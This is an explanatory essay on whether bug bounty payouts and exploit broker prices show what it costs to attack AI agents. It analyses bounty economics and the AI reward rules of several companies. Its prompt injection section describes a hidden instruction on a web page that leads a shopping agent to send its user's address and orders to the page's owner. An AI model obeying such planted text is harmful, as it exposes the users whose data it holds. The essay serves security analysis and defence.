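# Bug bounty payouts and exploit prices as evidence of what it costs to attack an AI agent

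## Exploits, bounties and what an attack costs

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward program, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying security flaws in its products. An exploit broker is a firm that buys secret ways of attacking such products and resells them, usually to governments, without telling the maker. Prices for both become public, mostly through published lists and occasionally through a leak or court case. People often treat these prices as a rough measure of security, reasoning that a phone must be hard to break into if a way in sells for millions. AI companies now run bounties too, including some for attacks on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can read outside content and take actions for a user. Whether prices indicate how hard an agent is to attack depends on what exactly the payment buys and who bears which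 costs.

### Flaws, exploits and chains

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Suppose a messaging app misjudges the size of certain image files and writes part of the image into memory that belongs to something else. Most such files would only crash the app. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to get an effect the attacker wants. In this case, it would be an image built so that the misplaced data runs as a program. On a modern phone, that program would still be confined to a sandbox, which separates each app from the rest of the device. The attacker would need a second exploit to get out of the sandbox and probably a third against the core of the operating system. An exploit chain is a set of exploits used together to get past successive layers of defence. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet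 know about, and so has had zero days to fix, or an exploit for such a vulnerability.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses separate names for the stages a flaw can pass through. A suspicion that a flaw may exist is a candidate report. It becomes an accepted vulnerability when the software's maintainers confirm it, and an exploitable one only when there is a credible path of attack under stated assumptions about the attacker. Many flaws never get from one stage to the next. The paper criticizes public debate for calling all of these "bugs" and counting them as if each had the same economic worth.

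### How a bounty report and a broker sale proceed

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a report explaining how to reproduce it. Staff triage the report, which means deciding whether it falls within the program's rules, how urgent it is and which team should have it. Someone then tries to reproduce the effect, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and judges how much harm it could do. If the report meets the acceptance rule (the conditions for payment), the company pays the researcher a sum called the payout. The reward ceiling is the most that the rules promise for that class of flaw. Engineers also have to write, review and ship a repair. Pesoli and colleagues count all of this as cost, so the payout is only part of what a report costs the company. They expect AI tools to make poor reports so easy to write that checking becomes the scarce resource.

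Bounties can have narrow acceptance rules. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that may not count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Among other things, it covers text from an attacker that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A method that works 40% of the time would not qualify, although it might still be very useful to a criminal who can send ten thousand emails.

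A flaw sold to a broker stays open, because brokers do not notify the maker. A repair would destroy the value of what they bought. The news site ForkLog attributes brokers' ability to outbid bounties to this exclusivity. Some of the best evidence on these sales comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses the emails to document the firm's zero-day purchases. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Insight Into the Zero-Day Vulnerability Business*, Tsyrklevich says the parties usually agree in advance which software versions the exploit must work on. The seller then delivers the exploit, and the buyer tests it and pays in instalments, which stop if the maker patches the flaw early. Each side has to trust the other, because the buyer could keep the exploit without paying and the seller could sell an "exclusive" exploit twice.

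Vitaliy Toropov, one of Hacking Team's suppliers, took about half the price of an exploit up front and a quarter in each of the next two months, so long as no patch appeared. For his third sale, he asked for full payment up front and promised to supply a replacement if the exploit was patched within two months. According to the copy of Tsyrklevich's article that Misovic (2015) posted to a mailing list, Hacking Team was wary of giving up its warranty, and after some miscommunication the payments stayed split. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes the same 50/25/25 schedule as typical of brokers. The NATO Association of Canada says the instalments discourage resale, because each extra user makes the exploit more likely to be discovered.

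Some contracts also cover upkeep. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. His contracts provided for an initial payment at sale and periodic payments for follow-on support, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A broker's price covers silence, exclusivity and often some months of keeping the exploit working. A bounty hunter normally sells a flaw to the software's maker so it can be repaired, and owes no support afterwards. Part of any gap between the two prices therefore pays for these extra terms rather than for the difficulty of finding the flaw.

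### Prompt injection

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to find and order a kettle for under $40. The agent has her delivery address and order history. One of the pages it opens contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI assistant to send the customer's address and past orders to the page's owner before continuing. She never sees it. The model behind the agent receives both her request and the page as text, and can't reliably tell which instructions she authorized. If it treats the hidden instruction as part of its task, it sends her data to the page's owner and then buys the kettle.

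This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them against its user's interest. The vulnerability is the agent's tendency to follow instructions it finds on a web page, and the exploit is a page whose wording succeeds in triggering it. There may be no faulty line of code to fix. The company can train the model to ignore such text, filter the text before it reaches the model, or make the agent ask before it sends anything. Each of these may lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. An attacker who has to get past all of these defenses at once needs something close to an exploit chain.

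In a direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction, for instance by telling a shop's customer-service agent to forget its refund policy, and the shop is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. The wording can overlap, since a phrase that weakens a model's refusals may also help a hidden instruction succeed, but the attacker and the injured party differ, and companies pay for the two separately. OpenAI's program accepts third-party injections but excludes jailbreaks, some of which are covered by private campaigns on topics such as biological risk. The price of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of what an injection costs, and vice versa.

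### What an attacker pays for

Attacker cost is everything an attacker spends on finding, building, delivering and maintaining an attack, including the risk of being caught. The search for a flaw comes first, and its cost is easy to understate, because most suspicions turn out to be wrong. Pesoli and colleagues write the cost of one confirmed finding as

$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

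where $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports, $C_V$ the cost of checking them, $N_c$ the number of candidates and $\pi_s$ the share that prove genuine. Take invented figures: a model produces 1,000 candidates for $10,000, an expert's time for checking them costs $40,000, and 50 are real. Each candidate cost $10 to generate, but each genuine flaw cost $1,000. If proving which of the 50 an attacker could exploit takes another $30,000 and ten pass, the figure rises to $8,000 apiece. The formula describes defenders' work, yet an attacker's search involves the same division by the share of candidates that survive.

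Developing a working exploit can be quick once the flaw has been found. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 presentation of research at the think tank RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. Developers finished over 70% of them within 31 days. This figure measures time rather than cost, and it excludes flaws that nobody managed to exploit. Ablon listed the cost of developing an exploit as a topic for further research.

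An attacker who has a flaw still has to get a result from it. Casey Ellis, who introduced himself on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) as the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, calls this work "conversion" in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026). It consists of reconnaissance of the target, infrastructure for the attack, skilled operators, and care not to be noticed. For a prompt injection, conversion may take only an email to someone whose agent reads the inbox. Getting one chosen person's shopping agent to open a particular page is harder.

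An exploit needs upkeep as soon as it works, because the vendor keeps changing the product. An update can break an exploit even if the vendor didn't know about the flaw. Ellis claims that on the best-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months, but he publishes no accounts to support this. His example is a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, which comes to $2.4 million after 12 months and $3.6 million after 18. For his claim to hold for that chain, it must have cost well under its price to make, perhaps half or less. Upkeep varies a good deal between products. RAND found that vulnerabilities in two categories of IT infrastructure lasted an average of 1,115 and 1,078 days, longer than in other kinds of software, and took this to suggest that exploits for them cost less to develop. For a prompt injection,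 upkeep means finding new wording whenever the company retrains the model or changes a filter.

The risk of an attack is hard to express in dollars. Using an exploit can expose it, and defenders may then patch the flaw, learn the technique and work out who sent it. Ellis calls an exposed exploit worse than worthless. Sellers also take risks. Williams received 87 months in prison, though for stealing trade secrets rather than for breaking into phones.

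Bounty hunters who follow the rules bear the cost of finding a flaw and developing an attack far enough to demonstrate it. They attack no victims, maintain nothing after the patch and have little to fear from the police. So a payout could at best be evidence of the cost to break, which is the least anyone would have to spend to find and build a working attack. This excludes the costs of delivery, upkeep and risk.

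### Cost, price and earnings

The cost of making an attack, the price a buyer pays for it and the money it earns its user can differ widely, even for a single injection. Suppose a researcher spends two days, worth $2,000 of her time, on a page that hijacks a shopping agent. For that work, the company might pay her $500 or $20,000, depending on its bounty rules. A thief using the same page might get a list of home addresses that nobody wants, or a fortune if the agent he hijacks works for a finance department.

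Pesoli and colleagues set out the influences on price as a function:

$$P_o = f(U_o, S_o, X_o, R_o, A_o)$$

For an outcome $o$, such as a confirmed finding or a proof of its impact, the price depends on its usefulness to the buyer ($U$), its scarcity ($S$), exclusivity and operational constraints ($X$), legal and disclosure risk ($R$), and the available substitutes ($A$). This account does not specify the function $f$ that relates price to these five terms, so nobody can compute a price from it. Production cost is not one of the terms. It matters because it limits supply, but in this account it does not determine the price by itself. Cost can be inferred from price only under strict conditions.

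The price of an exploit depends partly on its substitutes. If a stolen password opens the same inbox, a sensible buyer will not pay much more for an exploit than for the password, however hard the exploit was to build. An exploit can therefore sell for little even when the defence it breaks is strong, because there is a cheap way round that defence.

Bounties have an extra complication because the buyer sets the prices and may have motives other than matching payment to the work. The essay *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* describes rewards as mostly a way to compensate researchers and show appreciation, and considers $5,000 a pleasant return on a few days spent on a personal challenge. It proposes that companies price flaws by how difficult they are to find, which suggests that they don't generally do so already.

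### Four things for sale

Ellis argues that most confusion about these prices comes from treating four different goods as one. The table uses his four categories, and the last column applies them to the shopping agent.

| What changes hands | What it is | Who mostly buys it | With a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | A latent error that may never become an attack | Bug bounty programs | The agent sometimes obeys text on web pages |
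| A usable component | A proven way to get one useful effect from the flaw | Brokers, and firms that assemble chains | Wording that makes the agent change its task |
| A full chain | Components that together reach the attacker's goal | Governments and surveillance companies | A page that hijacks the agent, avoids the filter and gets the data out |
| Access | The target's data, messages or accounts | Intelligence services and other end customers | One named person's address and orders |

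The same flaw can appear in all four rows, with a different price in each. Access is the clearest example. Ellis cites a 2025 US indictment in which the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each compromised email account. Its customers were buying access to inboxes, and a guessed password would have served them as well as a zero-day, so those prices don't indicate how well the email provider had built its defences.

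The rows overlap. Ellis lists bounty programs as buyers of flaws, but his example is Apple, which offers its top reward of $2 million for full exploit chains. Pesoli and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this. For a defender, a working exploit is evidence that a flaw matters, but the defender ultimately wants to repair the flaw. OpenAI's rule on injection is consistent with this. Researchers must do more than point to a weakness; they must show that an agent leaks data or does harm at least half the time. The company then treats the report as a problem to fix, so it has no reason to pay for a secret, exclusive attack. It also doesn't have to match what a thief would earn, as long as enough researchers keep reporting.

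A low reward for prompt injection on an AI company's list therefore doesn't show by itself whether the attack is easy or the company chose to pay little. Injections might be so easy to find that researchers will supply them for very little. Or they might take weeks of skilled work, and the company might still have set a low price because it has a small budget, considers the harm limited, or already knows about the weakness and does not want to keep paying for new examples.

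## When a price can measure the cost of an attack

Researchers faced the same ambiguity long before companies sold AI agents. In the early 2000s, buyers could not tell secure software from insecure software, so a software maker gained little by spending on security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed that buyers compare products by their cost to break, defined as the lowest expected cost to any attacker. Cryptographers already estimated this for ciphers by pricing the cheapest equipment and the best known method for cracking one. Most software allows no such calculation, but Schechter thought a market could supply the figure. If someone offered money for flaws, the sums people accepted or left unclaimed would indicate what flaws cost to find.

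### Rewards as a measuring instrument

Suppose a firm wants to show that its product is harder to break than a rival's. It offers a reward for the first working exploit against the rival's product, and a tester accepts $100. Schechter reasoned that a criminal could have bought the same exploit from the tester for $100, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $100 and probably less. For its own product, the firm offers, say, $250 for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $250 would have done so for the profit, so the firm can claim that breaking its product costs at least $250. The comparison holds until the rival repairs the purchased flaw.

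A fixed reward gives only a rough measure of what a flaw costs. If nobody claims $20,000, the company doesn't learn whether a flaw would cost $21,000 or $2 million. If the reward is too generous, the company pays $20,000 each for flaws that people would have sold for $500. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposes starting the reward low, letting it rise until someone claims it, and then resetting it. Say Alice can find a flaw for $2,000 and Bob can find the same one for $5,000. Alice would like to wait for a higher price, but once the reward passes $5,000, Bob may take it. She will probably claim it between $2,000 and $5,000, which puts much tighter bounds on the cost than a fixed reward could.

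Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this market is really an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers. In a Dutch auction the price falls until a buyer accepts it, and here it rises until a seller does. His imaginary SecureCompany starts its reward at $250. After 32 days without a report the figure has reached $1,018, and the company sends out press releases about it. (He gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, but his sums use $1 an hour.)

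Ozment treated the scheme as an auction, which helped him find ways it could fail. Testers might agree to hold back their reports until the price had climbed, which would make flaws look more expensive than they were. The company might plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it to reset a high reward to its starting level. It might also avoid paying for a genuine report by rejecting it as a duplicate. Schechter's design therefore included a trusted third party to check reports and pay for them, and Ozment wanted that party to hold the prize money in advance. He also warned that a cap on the reward discourages people from taking part.

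Modern bounties keep little of this design, because the company (or a platform it hires) decides what a report is worth after someone submits it. Inferring the cost of an attack from a claimed or unclaimed reward therefore requires more care.

### What a claimed reward shows

Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a web page that hijacks its shopping agent. The finder may have spent more than that, because money may not have been her only reason to do the work. Ozment noted that security analysts reported flaws to software makers before they could expect any payment, and he took their reward to be reputation. If the finder values public credit at $5,000, she could sensibly have spent up to $25,000.

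She also had to commit to the search before she knew how it would go. If she planned for a week and the search took six months, she would still accept the $20,000, because refusing it would not give her the time back. The payment is therefore better evidence of what she expected the search to cost than of what it did cost.

Luck makes a bigger difference. If 100 people each search for 40 hours, with time worth $100 an hour, and one succeeds, the winner has spent $4,000 but the group has spent $400,000. An attacker starting from nothing, with the same 1% chance per attempt, should expect to spend about $400,000. Schechter's definition uses expected cost, so the larger figure is the relevant one. People may still join such a search for a 1% chance at $20,000, which has an expected value of $200, because they misjudge the odds or enjoy searching.

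Schechter's own argument avoids these problems because it is based on what a criminal could have paid the tester. But it holds only if the tester would sell to a criminal at the same price as to a company. Many testers would refuse, or would charge a criminal much more because of the legal risk.

Even the price in an actual criminal sale can be misleading, because sellers can sell copies of the same exploit. *The Market Price of a Vulnerability*, a 2006 post on the Financial Cryptography blog, gave $4,000 as the price of a flaw in how Windows displayed certain image files. According to an analyst at the security firm Kaspersky, someone found the flaw around December 1, 2005, exploit code followed within days, and two or three competing Russian groups were soon selling the exploit for that amount. But a group that sold 20 copies would have taken in $80,000. The $4,000 is a fair maximum for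 what a buyer needed to spend that month, but weak evidence of what it cost to find the flaw.

When someone claims a reward, the finder's cost was probably less than the reward plus the value of the reputation it brought. The claim is good evidence that an attack was possible at that price for someone with the finder's skill and luck.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

For an unclaimed reward, the important figure is what a searcher expected to receive. Let $R$ be the reward, $q$ the chance that the company accepts a working attack and pays for it, and $w$ the value of an hour of the searcher's time. Leaving reputation aside, a search that should take $h$ hours is worth starting only if

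$$h < \frac{qR}{w}$$

Suppose a company offers $20,000 for a working attack and a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour. If payment were certain, searching would be worthwhile for up to 200 hours. But if the company pays for only a quarter of working attacks, because it calls some duplicates, rules others out of scope and can't reproduce the rest, the expected payment is $5,000 and searching is worthwhile for only up to 50 hours. Nobody working for money would look for an attack that takes 120 hours to find, even if one existed. An unclaimed offer is therefore evidence that an attack costs at least 50 hours, or $5,000, which is a quarter of the advertised sum. If researchers believe their chance of being paid is only 10%, that minimum falls to 20 hours, even if the company actually pays far more often.

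An unclaimed bounty suggests a minimum cost for an attack only if enough people searched for one. Suppose an agent has one flaw, the bounty is $5,000, and a skilled person has an even chance of finding the flaw in 20 hours. Her time costs $2,000 and her expected return is $2,500, so she tries. A second searcher would raise the chance that somebody finds the flaw to 75%, but only the first report earns money. Each searcher could then expect half of 75% of $5,000, or $1,875, which is less than the time is worth. If people search only for money, just one person will search, and the flaw will survive half the time even though it was cheap to find. If ten people searched anyway, for fun or for credit, the chance that all of them missed it would be about one in a thousand. An unclaimed bounty is therefore much stronger evidence that no such flaw exists when ten people have searched than when one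 has, but outsiders rarely know how many people looked. They also can't tell whether a report was rejected or none was submitted.

A finder may also have taken the flaw elsewhere. According to Ozment, the maker never hears of a flaw if the finder prefers to exploit it himself, or if it is worth more on the black market than the reward. He adds that a tester can report a flaw and then sell it to criminals, who can use it until the patch arrives.

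The minimum also depends on repairs. In Schechter's proposal, the company fixes each reported flaw until reports stop, which assumes that every repair leaves fewer easy flaws behind. Eric Rescorla, whose argument Ozment discusses, doubted that finding and fixing flaws reduces the total cost of security breaches. If software contains a great many flaws scattered at random, removing one hardly affects the next attacker's search. Ozment thought that some flaws are easier to find than others and that the easy ones run out first. In his later dissertation, he found evidence that people were detecting vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system at a falling rate, which supports his view for that one product.

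Prompt injection may be closer to Rescorla's case. A company can train its agent to ignore one wording and leave thousands of others that work. If researchers keep submitting new ones for $20,000 each, the company can't claim that an attack costs more than $20,000, however many it has fixed. A minimum cost can also become out of date. Ozment observed that new reports often arrive in a burst after a product's release, because customers use it in environments that testers never tried. Similarly, if an agent could only read web pages last month but can read email today, a reward that went unclaimed last month is no evidence of what it costs to attack the agent through email.

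### Other markets for the same information

Rewards are only one way to get a price. In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk at the hackers' conference 22C3, Böhme said the market for vulnerability information was neither structured nor liquid, which makes any single price in it hard to interpret. He compared several designs, including bug challenges, bug auctions, insurance against attacks, and "vulnerability brokers", which at the time meant clubs that bought reports and circulated them to subscribers. These clubs differed from exploit brokers because the product's maker could subscribe and repair the flaw. In a passage that Financial Cryptography quotes, Böhme said the clubs' annual subscription cost more than ten times what they paid for a report. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, noted that two such firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, were openly buying vulnerabilities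 but did not publish their prices.

Böhme preferred exploit derivatives, which are pairs of contracts. One pays out if somebody finds a vulnerability in a given program by a set date, and the other pays out if nobody does. If each pays $100 and the contract on a discovery trades at $30, traders put the chance of a discovery at roughly 30%, and the price moves as soon as they learn something new. Böhme also judged insurance acceptable, though less efficient because of its transaction costs, and he presented the comparison as a starting point for discussion. However, a derivative's price measures only the probability of a discovery. The contract can trade at $30 because the program is hard to break or because few people care to try, so estimating the cost of breaking it requires other evidence.

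### When an attack pays

Whether anyone will attack a system depends on what they could gain as well as what it costs to break. Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, assuming, in a footnote, that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Attackers of widely used software can spread the cost this way. Ozment therefore compared the unclaimed reward with the total value of everything the product protects across all customers and installations, and conceded that for a popular product this total would almost certainly be larger. He thought the difficulty of turning access into money offered some protection.

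An attack is profitable if

$$N \cdot s \cdot v > F + D$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $s$ the share of attempts that succeed, $v$ the value of each success, $F$ the fixed cost of finding and building the attack, and $D$ the cost of delivering it to all the targets. Upkeep and the risk of arrest belong on the right-hand side too, but the example leaves them out.

Suppose a prompt injection against a shopping agent costs $60,000 to develop. Each attempt costs one cent to deliver, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success is worth $20 to the attacker.

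| Targets | Income | Development and delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $60,100 | Loss of $56,100 |
| 154,000 | $61,600 | $61,540 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | $400,000 | $70,000 | Profit of $330,000 |

The attack is equally hard to build in every row. It becomes worthwhile because the attacker can reuse the same wording against every copy of the agent. If the company improves its defences until only 0.2% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs about two million targets to break even, 13 times as many as before. A single well-chosen victim can also make the attack worthwhile. A 10% chance of success against a finance department's agent, with $1 million within reach, is worth $100,000 on average, which would more than cover the $60,000.

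An attack like the one in the table may never earn a bounty. Under OpenAI's 50% rule, its finder would receive nothing. For that attack $q$ is zero, so an unclaimed reward of any size doesn't set a minimum on the attack's cost.

### The reward that suits the company

A company running a bounty for its own benefit has little reason to set the reward at the cost to break. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a profit-seeking software company whose product may contain a severe flaw at release. Ethical experts look for the flaw to claim the reward, criminals look for it to exploit it, and whoever finds it first takes everything. In the main version of the model, each ethical expert chooses an effort of

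$$\alpha = \frac{K(r+p)}{(n+m)\,c_w}$$

Here $K$ is the probability that a severe flaw remains, $p$ the reward, $r$ the value of the reputation that comes with finding it, $n$ and $m$ the numbers of experts and criminals, and $c_w$ a measure of how costly effort is for an expert. A criminal's effort has the same form, with the expected illicit gain $W$ in place of $r+p$ and the criminal's own cost $c_b$ in place of $c_w$. Both groups work harder when the prize is bigger and less hard when more people are competing for it.

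A higher reward makes it more likely that an ethical expert will find a flaw before a criminal does, but the company also pays more each time an expert succeeds. According to Gal-Or and colleagues, the best reward for a severe flaw depends on the company's exposure to losses, the criminals' expected gains and the benefit to the experts' reputations.

A simplified case shows the directions. Take one expert and one criminal, and a company that only wants to keep the expected total of rewards and breach losses as low as possible once a flaw exists. This ignores the release date and the costs of uncontrolled disclosure, both of which the full model includes. With the model's probabilities for who wins the race, and $L$ for the loss from a breach, the best reward is

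$$p^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(L - r + \frac{c_w}{c_b}W - \frac{2c_w}{K}\right)$$

The figures below are invented. In the starting case, a breach would cost the company $500,000, the criminal expects to gain $100,000, reputation is worth $20,000, the chance that a flaw remains is 50%, and both cost measures are $100,000. Each later row changes one thing from the starting case.

| Change | Best reward |
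|---|---|
| None | $90,000 |
| A breach would cost the company $1 million | $340,000 |
| The criminal expects to gain $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Reputation is worth $60,000 to the expert | $70,000 |
| Searching becomes 10% more costly for both sides | $70,000 |

The reward almost quadruples when a breach becomes more damaging, although the flaw is no harder to find. In the last row, the product is harder to attack but the reward falls, because each extra dollar buys less additional searching. The simplified formula exaggerates how smoothly people respond to money, but it still shows that a reward can move in the opposite direction to the difficulty of an attack. Gal-Or and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in the full model. If new tools cut criminals' costs by more than they cut ethical experts' costs, the company's best reward for severe flaws rises. An outsider might take the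 increase as a sign of stronger defences, even though attacking had become cheaper.

The model assumes that ethical hackers never change sides, so criminals' gains affect the reward only by making criminals search harder. Schechter's tester, by contrast, could sell to a company or to a criminal, so the company had to offer at least as much as the criminal would. If some researchers would change sides, a company might have a further reason to raise its reward, and that increase would also reflect what attackers earn.

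Under the pricing function of Pesoli and colleagues, the same difficulty applies to every kind of buyer. A difference between two prices indicates a difference in cost only if the influences in that function, such as usefulness and substitutes, are about the same for both products. An injection against an email agent with 100 million users might sell for many times the price of one against an agent with a million users, even if each took a week to write. Attackers also widely use the substitutes that hold down an exploit's price. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which the paper cites, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 22% of breaches and by phishing in 16%, compared with 20% for exploiting a vulnerability.

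### Conditions for reading a price as a cost

A price is evidence of what an attack costs to find and build to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. Somebody paid it. An advertised ceiling is only an offer, and Ellis cautions that a broker's published list is no record of sales. An offer that nobody has taken up can at most support a minimum.
2. The money bought a working attack. If it also bought exclusivity, months of support or access to one person's data, the price overstates the cost of the attack by an unknown amount.
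3. The acceptance rule covers the attacks that would be useful to an attacker. A program that excludes unreliable methods provides no evidence about what those methods cost.
4. For a claimed reward, there is some indication of what else the finder gained and how many people searched without success. Otherwise the payment is a maximum for one possibly lucky person.
5. For an unclaimed reward, enough skilled people knew of the offer, had access to the system, actually searched and had no better buyer. The minimum is then the payment they expected, which is the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it.
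6. The price belongs to the system in question. The maker has repaired what people reported, and has not since retrained the model, changed its filters or connected it to new tools.
7. The price was free to move with the supply of attacks. If the company chose the sum to fit its budget or its expected losses, the size of the reward is not evidence of cost, though it still matters whether people claim it.
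8. In a comparison between two products, the attacks are about equally useful to the buyer, carry similar legal risks and have similar substitutes.

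## What AI companies' published reward rules pay for

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta publish rules on which flaws in their AI products they will pay for, usually with a maximum reward for each kind of flaw. The harm an attack does explains these maximums better than the cost of the attack, though Microsoft's are harder to explain that way. Maximums based on harm would be the same for all attacks with the same effect, however much work they took to find, while maximums based on cost would be higher for better-defended agents, even if the attack did the same damage to users.

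### Which prompt injections qualify

In October 2025, Google opened the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, a bug bounty for its AI products. Press accounts disagree about whether it covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases in which a model pursues something its maker did not intend) as out of scope. But OODA Loop reports that Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include two indirect prompt injections, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

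The accounts conflict less than they seem to. SecurityWeek also reports that Google accepts attacks that modify a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. According to heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, Google accepts injections that the victim can't see and that change the state of the victim's account. So an injection qualifies if it affects another person's account, data or devices, but not if it only makes the model produce bad text.

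Google wants users to report bad text through the feedback button in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that these reports include the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google had already drawn a related distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI issues before the new program. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, and the product needs protection against people exploiting it at scale. Prompt injection resembles both. An email agent has to read messages from strangers, so Google can't just remove the feature that lets the attacker in, but a victim whose email leaks is harmed as much as if a coding error had leaked it.

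Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of the company's AI assistant and treats injections as "inference manipulation". Microsoft (2023) rates their severity by how the product uses the manipulated response. By that standard, an instruction that changes the wording of a summary is less severe than one that changes where an email goes. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for an injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker, such as a command that makes Copilot insult the person who typed it. It also excludes attacks that only extract the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user.

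One of Microsoft's exclusions can make its rewards a very misleading guide to the cost of an attack. The company may decline to pay for a whole category of flaw while it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Suppose researchers find dozens of ways to make an assistant leak data through the links it displays, and Microsoft starts work on a general defence. Until that defence is ready, the next variant may earn nothing, even though the attack is probably cheaper than it will ever be again, because the method is well known and nothing blocks it.

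The OpenAI safety program with the 50% rule covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and the connectors that give agents access to email, databases and file storage, according to the news site DIGIT. Besides injections, OpenAI will consider other harmful actions by its agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. It may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The last condition favours flaws that engineers can repair one at a time, so a researcher who showed that an agent generally follows instructions on web pages too readily might have trouble meeting it.

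Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws. For agents, 0DIN sorts violations into reading data, writing data and executing commands. It grades each attack by its effect and by how it reaches the victim. It rates a malicious document that hijacks an agent without any action by the victim as more severe than one that depends on deceiving a person. It pays nothing if the victim must paste the attacker's prompt into the agent.

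All these programs pay for an effect on someone else. This makes them more relevant to real attacks than a prize for getting a model to say something rude, but it also means that the price of an injection depends on what the agent can access.

### The ceilings

The figures in the table come from different dates. Google's are from the launch of its program. Meta's come from its *Payout guidelines* and date from August 2026, shortly before it launched Muse, a personal agent that users give access to their accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that OpenAI revised the amounts for its separate security program in November 2026.

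| Program and date | Accepted effect | Ceiling | Among the exclusions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI, October 2025 | Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones | Jailbreaks, offensive or false text | SecurityWeek |
| Google AI, October 2025 | Getting sensitive data out | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others | As above | SecurityWeek |
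| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Inference manipulation that affects another user | $8,000 | Categories awaiting a broad mitigation, leaks of the system prompt | Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February–March 2026 | The same, in the workplace version | $8,000 | As above, plus badly designed agents that users built | Microsoft |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Hijacking an agent to leak data or do harm, at least half the time | No amount in the announcement | Jailbreaks, policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | OpenAI |
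| OpenAI security, November 2026 | A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex | $30,000, or $100,000 if exceptional, before bonuses | Safety problems that aren't security flaws belong in the safety program | Help Net Security |
| Meta, August 2026 | Access to private user content | $130,000 | Denial of service, spam, social engineering | Meta |
| Meta, August 2026 | Prompt smuggling | $5,000 | As above | Meta |
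| Meta, August 2026 | Escape from a virtual machine | $300,000 | Attacks on hardware and firmware | Meta |

OpenAI normally handles injections under its safety program, while the November ceilings apply to security vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that lets a stranger take over a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's staff may move a report from one program to the other, so some injections might earn the higher sums, but the $100,000 figure doesn't show what OpenAI generally pays for injections.

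Some of these amounts also depend on how well the researcher writes the report, and a company may reasonably pay more for a clear one because it saves engineers time. Google's highest base reward is $20,000, but its multipliers for reports can raise the payment for a single issue to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. For a critical case of inference manipulation, Microsoft pays $8,000 for a high-quality report, $5,000 for a medium one and $2,000 for a poor one. A researcher who found such an attack in an afternoon and documented it well could therefore earn four times as much as one who spent a month on an equally severe attack and documented it badly.

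The workplace version of Copilot is probably a more interesting target than the consumer version, because it works in Outlook, Teams and Word and can access a company's mail and files. Microsoft's reward program for the workplace version was open only to participants in a live hacking event, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. If nobody claimed the full $8,000, that would be evidence only about a small group of people over 30 days. Microsoft may pay for similar flaws at other times through related programs.

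### Prices that follow harm

Meta provides the clearest comparison. It offers up to $130,000 each for taking over a user's account and for accessing private user content. The second ceiling also applies to prompt smuggling, access to internal Meta data and triggering privileged actions. This group probably covers Meta AI, the company's assistant, because prompt smuggling makes sense only for a language model and Meta includes the assistant's website in its bounty. Taking over an account might require a mistake in the code that resets passwords, while getting an assistant to reveal someone's private content might require only a well-worded paragraph. The equal ceilings probably reflect the similar damage the two attacks do, since both expose a user's private life to a stranger, rather than the work they take.

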